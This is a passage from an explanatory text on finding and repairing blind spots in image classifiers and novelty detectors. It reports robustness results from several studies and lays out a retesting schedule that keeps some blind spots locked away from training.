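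At first the classifier got every aeroplane, giraffe and clock wrong, with an average confidence of 0.785, compared with 0.678 for its mistakes on familiar classes. By the ninth round the two averages no longer differed significantly. Many unknown unknowns had become known unknowns, which an operator can send to a person. Overall accuracy rose from 46% to 82% by the tenth round and then levelled off.

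But the repair also doubled the error rate on birds, zebras and trains, from 5.7% to 11.7% over 19 rounds. The rate rose even though the program had been moving the most suspicious images out of the test pool, which should have made the later tests easier. Han and colleagues drew a new test set each round, always from the same six classes, so the results show that the three planted blind spots shrank, but not whether others existed.

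The search that finds the most mistakes isn't always the best for improving the classifier. Han and colleagues' method found a larger number of confident mistakes than Bansal and Weld's coverage search. But with up to 500 added images, coverage search improved the classifier more, because the mistakes it found were spread more evenly over the missing classes.

Retraining on known mistakes does little for blind spots nobody has found. In their comparison of people with GPT-3.5, Lippmann and colleagues tried to reach those blind spots by asking for a second, different cause of each mistake. One mistake came from changing "haphazard" to "thoughtless" in a film review. One person suggested that swapping "bad" for "evil" might cause a similar mistake, and someone then wrote a new review using that idea. Retraining on texts like these left the models' accuracy almost unchanged, but about four in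 five of the confident mistakes remained.

These two studies repaired classifiers. An engineer repairing a novelty detector must choose whether to train the classifier on a new class, which makes aeroplanes familiar, or train the detector to flag them. A traffic-sign system does not need an aeroplane class, so the aeroplane images its detector missed belong in the background class.

### What a repair leaves open

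A detector protected against one kind of search can still fail against another, as GOOD did on tilted and shifted photos. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in four other detectors whose training was meant to protect them from small pixel changes. One of these, ROWL, is a version of Sehwag and colleagues' background-class method. The table gives AUROCs after the search over small pixel changes and after the affine search over tilts and shifts.

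| Detector | House numbers, pixel changes | House numbers, tilts and shifts | Faces, pixel changes | Faces, tilts and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.992 | 0.867 |
| ACET | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.952 | 0.593 |
| ROWL | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.809 | 0.374 |
| GOOD | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.852 | 0.580 |
| CEDA | 0.690 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.343 |

ROWL and CEDA scored above 0.98 on the unaltered faces but did worse than guessing on tilted and shifted ones. GOOD's proofs don't cover a tilt, which changes many pixels by far more than the limit the proofs assume.

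Even different ways of making small changes can expose different gaps. Li and colleagues trained their sharpness-aware detector, SaGD, on images altered by an attack called Jitter. Training on altered images tends to produce a network whose loss changes sharply when its weights $\theta$ change slightly, so they also minimise this sharpness:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta)$$

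SaGD missed 27.7% of novel images at a 5% false alarm rate with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, averaged over unaltered images and five attacks. ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' detector, missed 42.6%, and ATOM missed 56.1%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the figures were 49.9%, 67.6% and 76.8%.

The researchers then replaced Jitter with other attacks during training and left the rest of the method unchanged. These are the resulting miss rates on CIFAR-10:

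| Attack used in training | No attack | PGD | Jitter | FAB | FGSM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter | 22% | 29% | 26% | 29% | 37% | 22% |
| PGD | 87% | 96% | 95% | 88% | 20% | 87% |
| FAB | 87% | 43% | 94% | 43% | 99% | 44% |

The detector trained on PGD did well only against FGSM, a one-step relative of PGD. A tester who used only FGSM would have preferred it to the detector trained on Jitter, which was far better everywhere else.

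SaGD's good results have limits too. The attacks came from a toolbox built to fool classifiers, so an attack aimed directly at the novelty score might cause more misses. Doubling the budget of the PGD attack roughly doubled the miss rate. Neither Li and colleagues nor Stoica and colleagues tested their defences on a search over realistic images, which the ROSS paper leaves to future work.

### A schedule for repair and retesting

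An engineer who retrains a detector on its misses needs to know whether it has also improved on other misses. If she trains on half of the pink images and tests on the other half, a good result may show only that the detector has learned to flag pink. She should instead keep whole blind spots out of training and use them for the test.

Suppose her first search finds 240 confirmed misses, which she sorts into 12 blind spots. She could proceed as follows:

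1. Assign six blind spots at random to repair and lock the other six away. Put any that probably share a cause, such as pink balloons and pink posters, on the same side.
2. For each blind spot, collect 200 random examples without using the detector's scores to choose them. Keep these for testing, and measure the miss rate on the six repair blind spots.
3. Try a lower threshold. If it costs too many false alarms, retrain on the misses from the six repair blind spots and on further examples of each.
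4. Set the threshold again on familiar photos, because retraining changes the scores. Check the false alarm rate and the classifier's accuracy on other familiar photos.
5. Run the old and new detectors on the test examples from the six repaired blind spots and from two of the locked ones.
6. Search again with a method that played no part in training. If the training images came from a GAN, use an image editor or paid people. Give the search the same budget against the old detector and the new one.
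7. Move the two opened blind spots to the repair side, add any new finds, and start the next round. Open two more locked blind spots each time.

Step 7 is necessary because the engineer will use what she learned from the opened blind spots in her next change, even if she never trains on them. The six blind spots locked at the start are enough for three rounds.

The first round might produce these made-up results:

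| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Miss rate, six repaired blind spots | 40% | 6% |
| Miss rate, two locked blind spots | 38% | 31% |
| Misses found by the new search | 25 | 18 |

The repair worked well on blind spots where the detector had training examples and helped only a little elsewhere. If the engineer had split every blind spot between training and testing, she might have seen only the drop from 40% to 6% and thought the problem was nearly solved. The miss rates on the two locked blind spots, measured on 400 test images, each have a standard error of about 2.5 points, but two blind spots are too few to predict how the repair will affect others.

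Running the new search on the old detector tests whether the search can find misses. If it found 25 in the old detector and none in the new one, that would be good evidence of improvement, unless retraining had merely made the new detector harder to search. If it found none in either, the search would probably be too weak to provide much evidence, since the old detector is known to have blind spots.

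The engineer should record failed searches as carefully as successful ones. A useful entry includes the detector's version and threshold, the search space, the budget, the number of candidates that people rejected as not novel, and the lowest score. For example, the engineer might record that a search of 2 million images of cats, tilted by up to 45 degrees, found no misses, and that the lowest score was 0.34 against a threshold of 0.30. Another tester could then see that nobody had tried fog, and that a slightly longer search might have found a miss.
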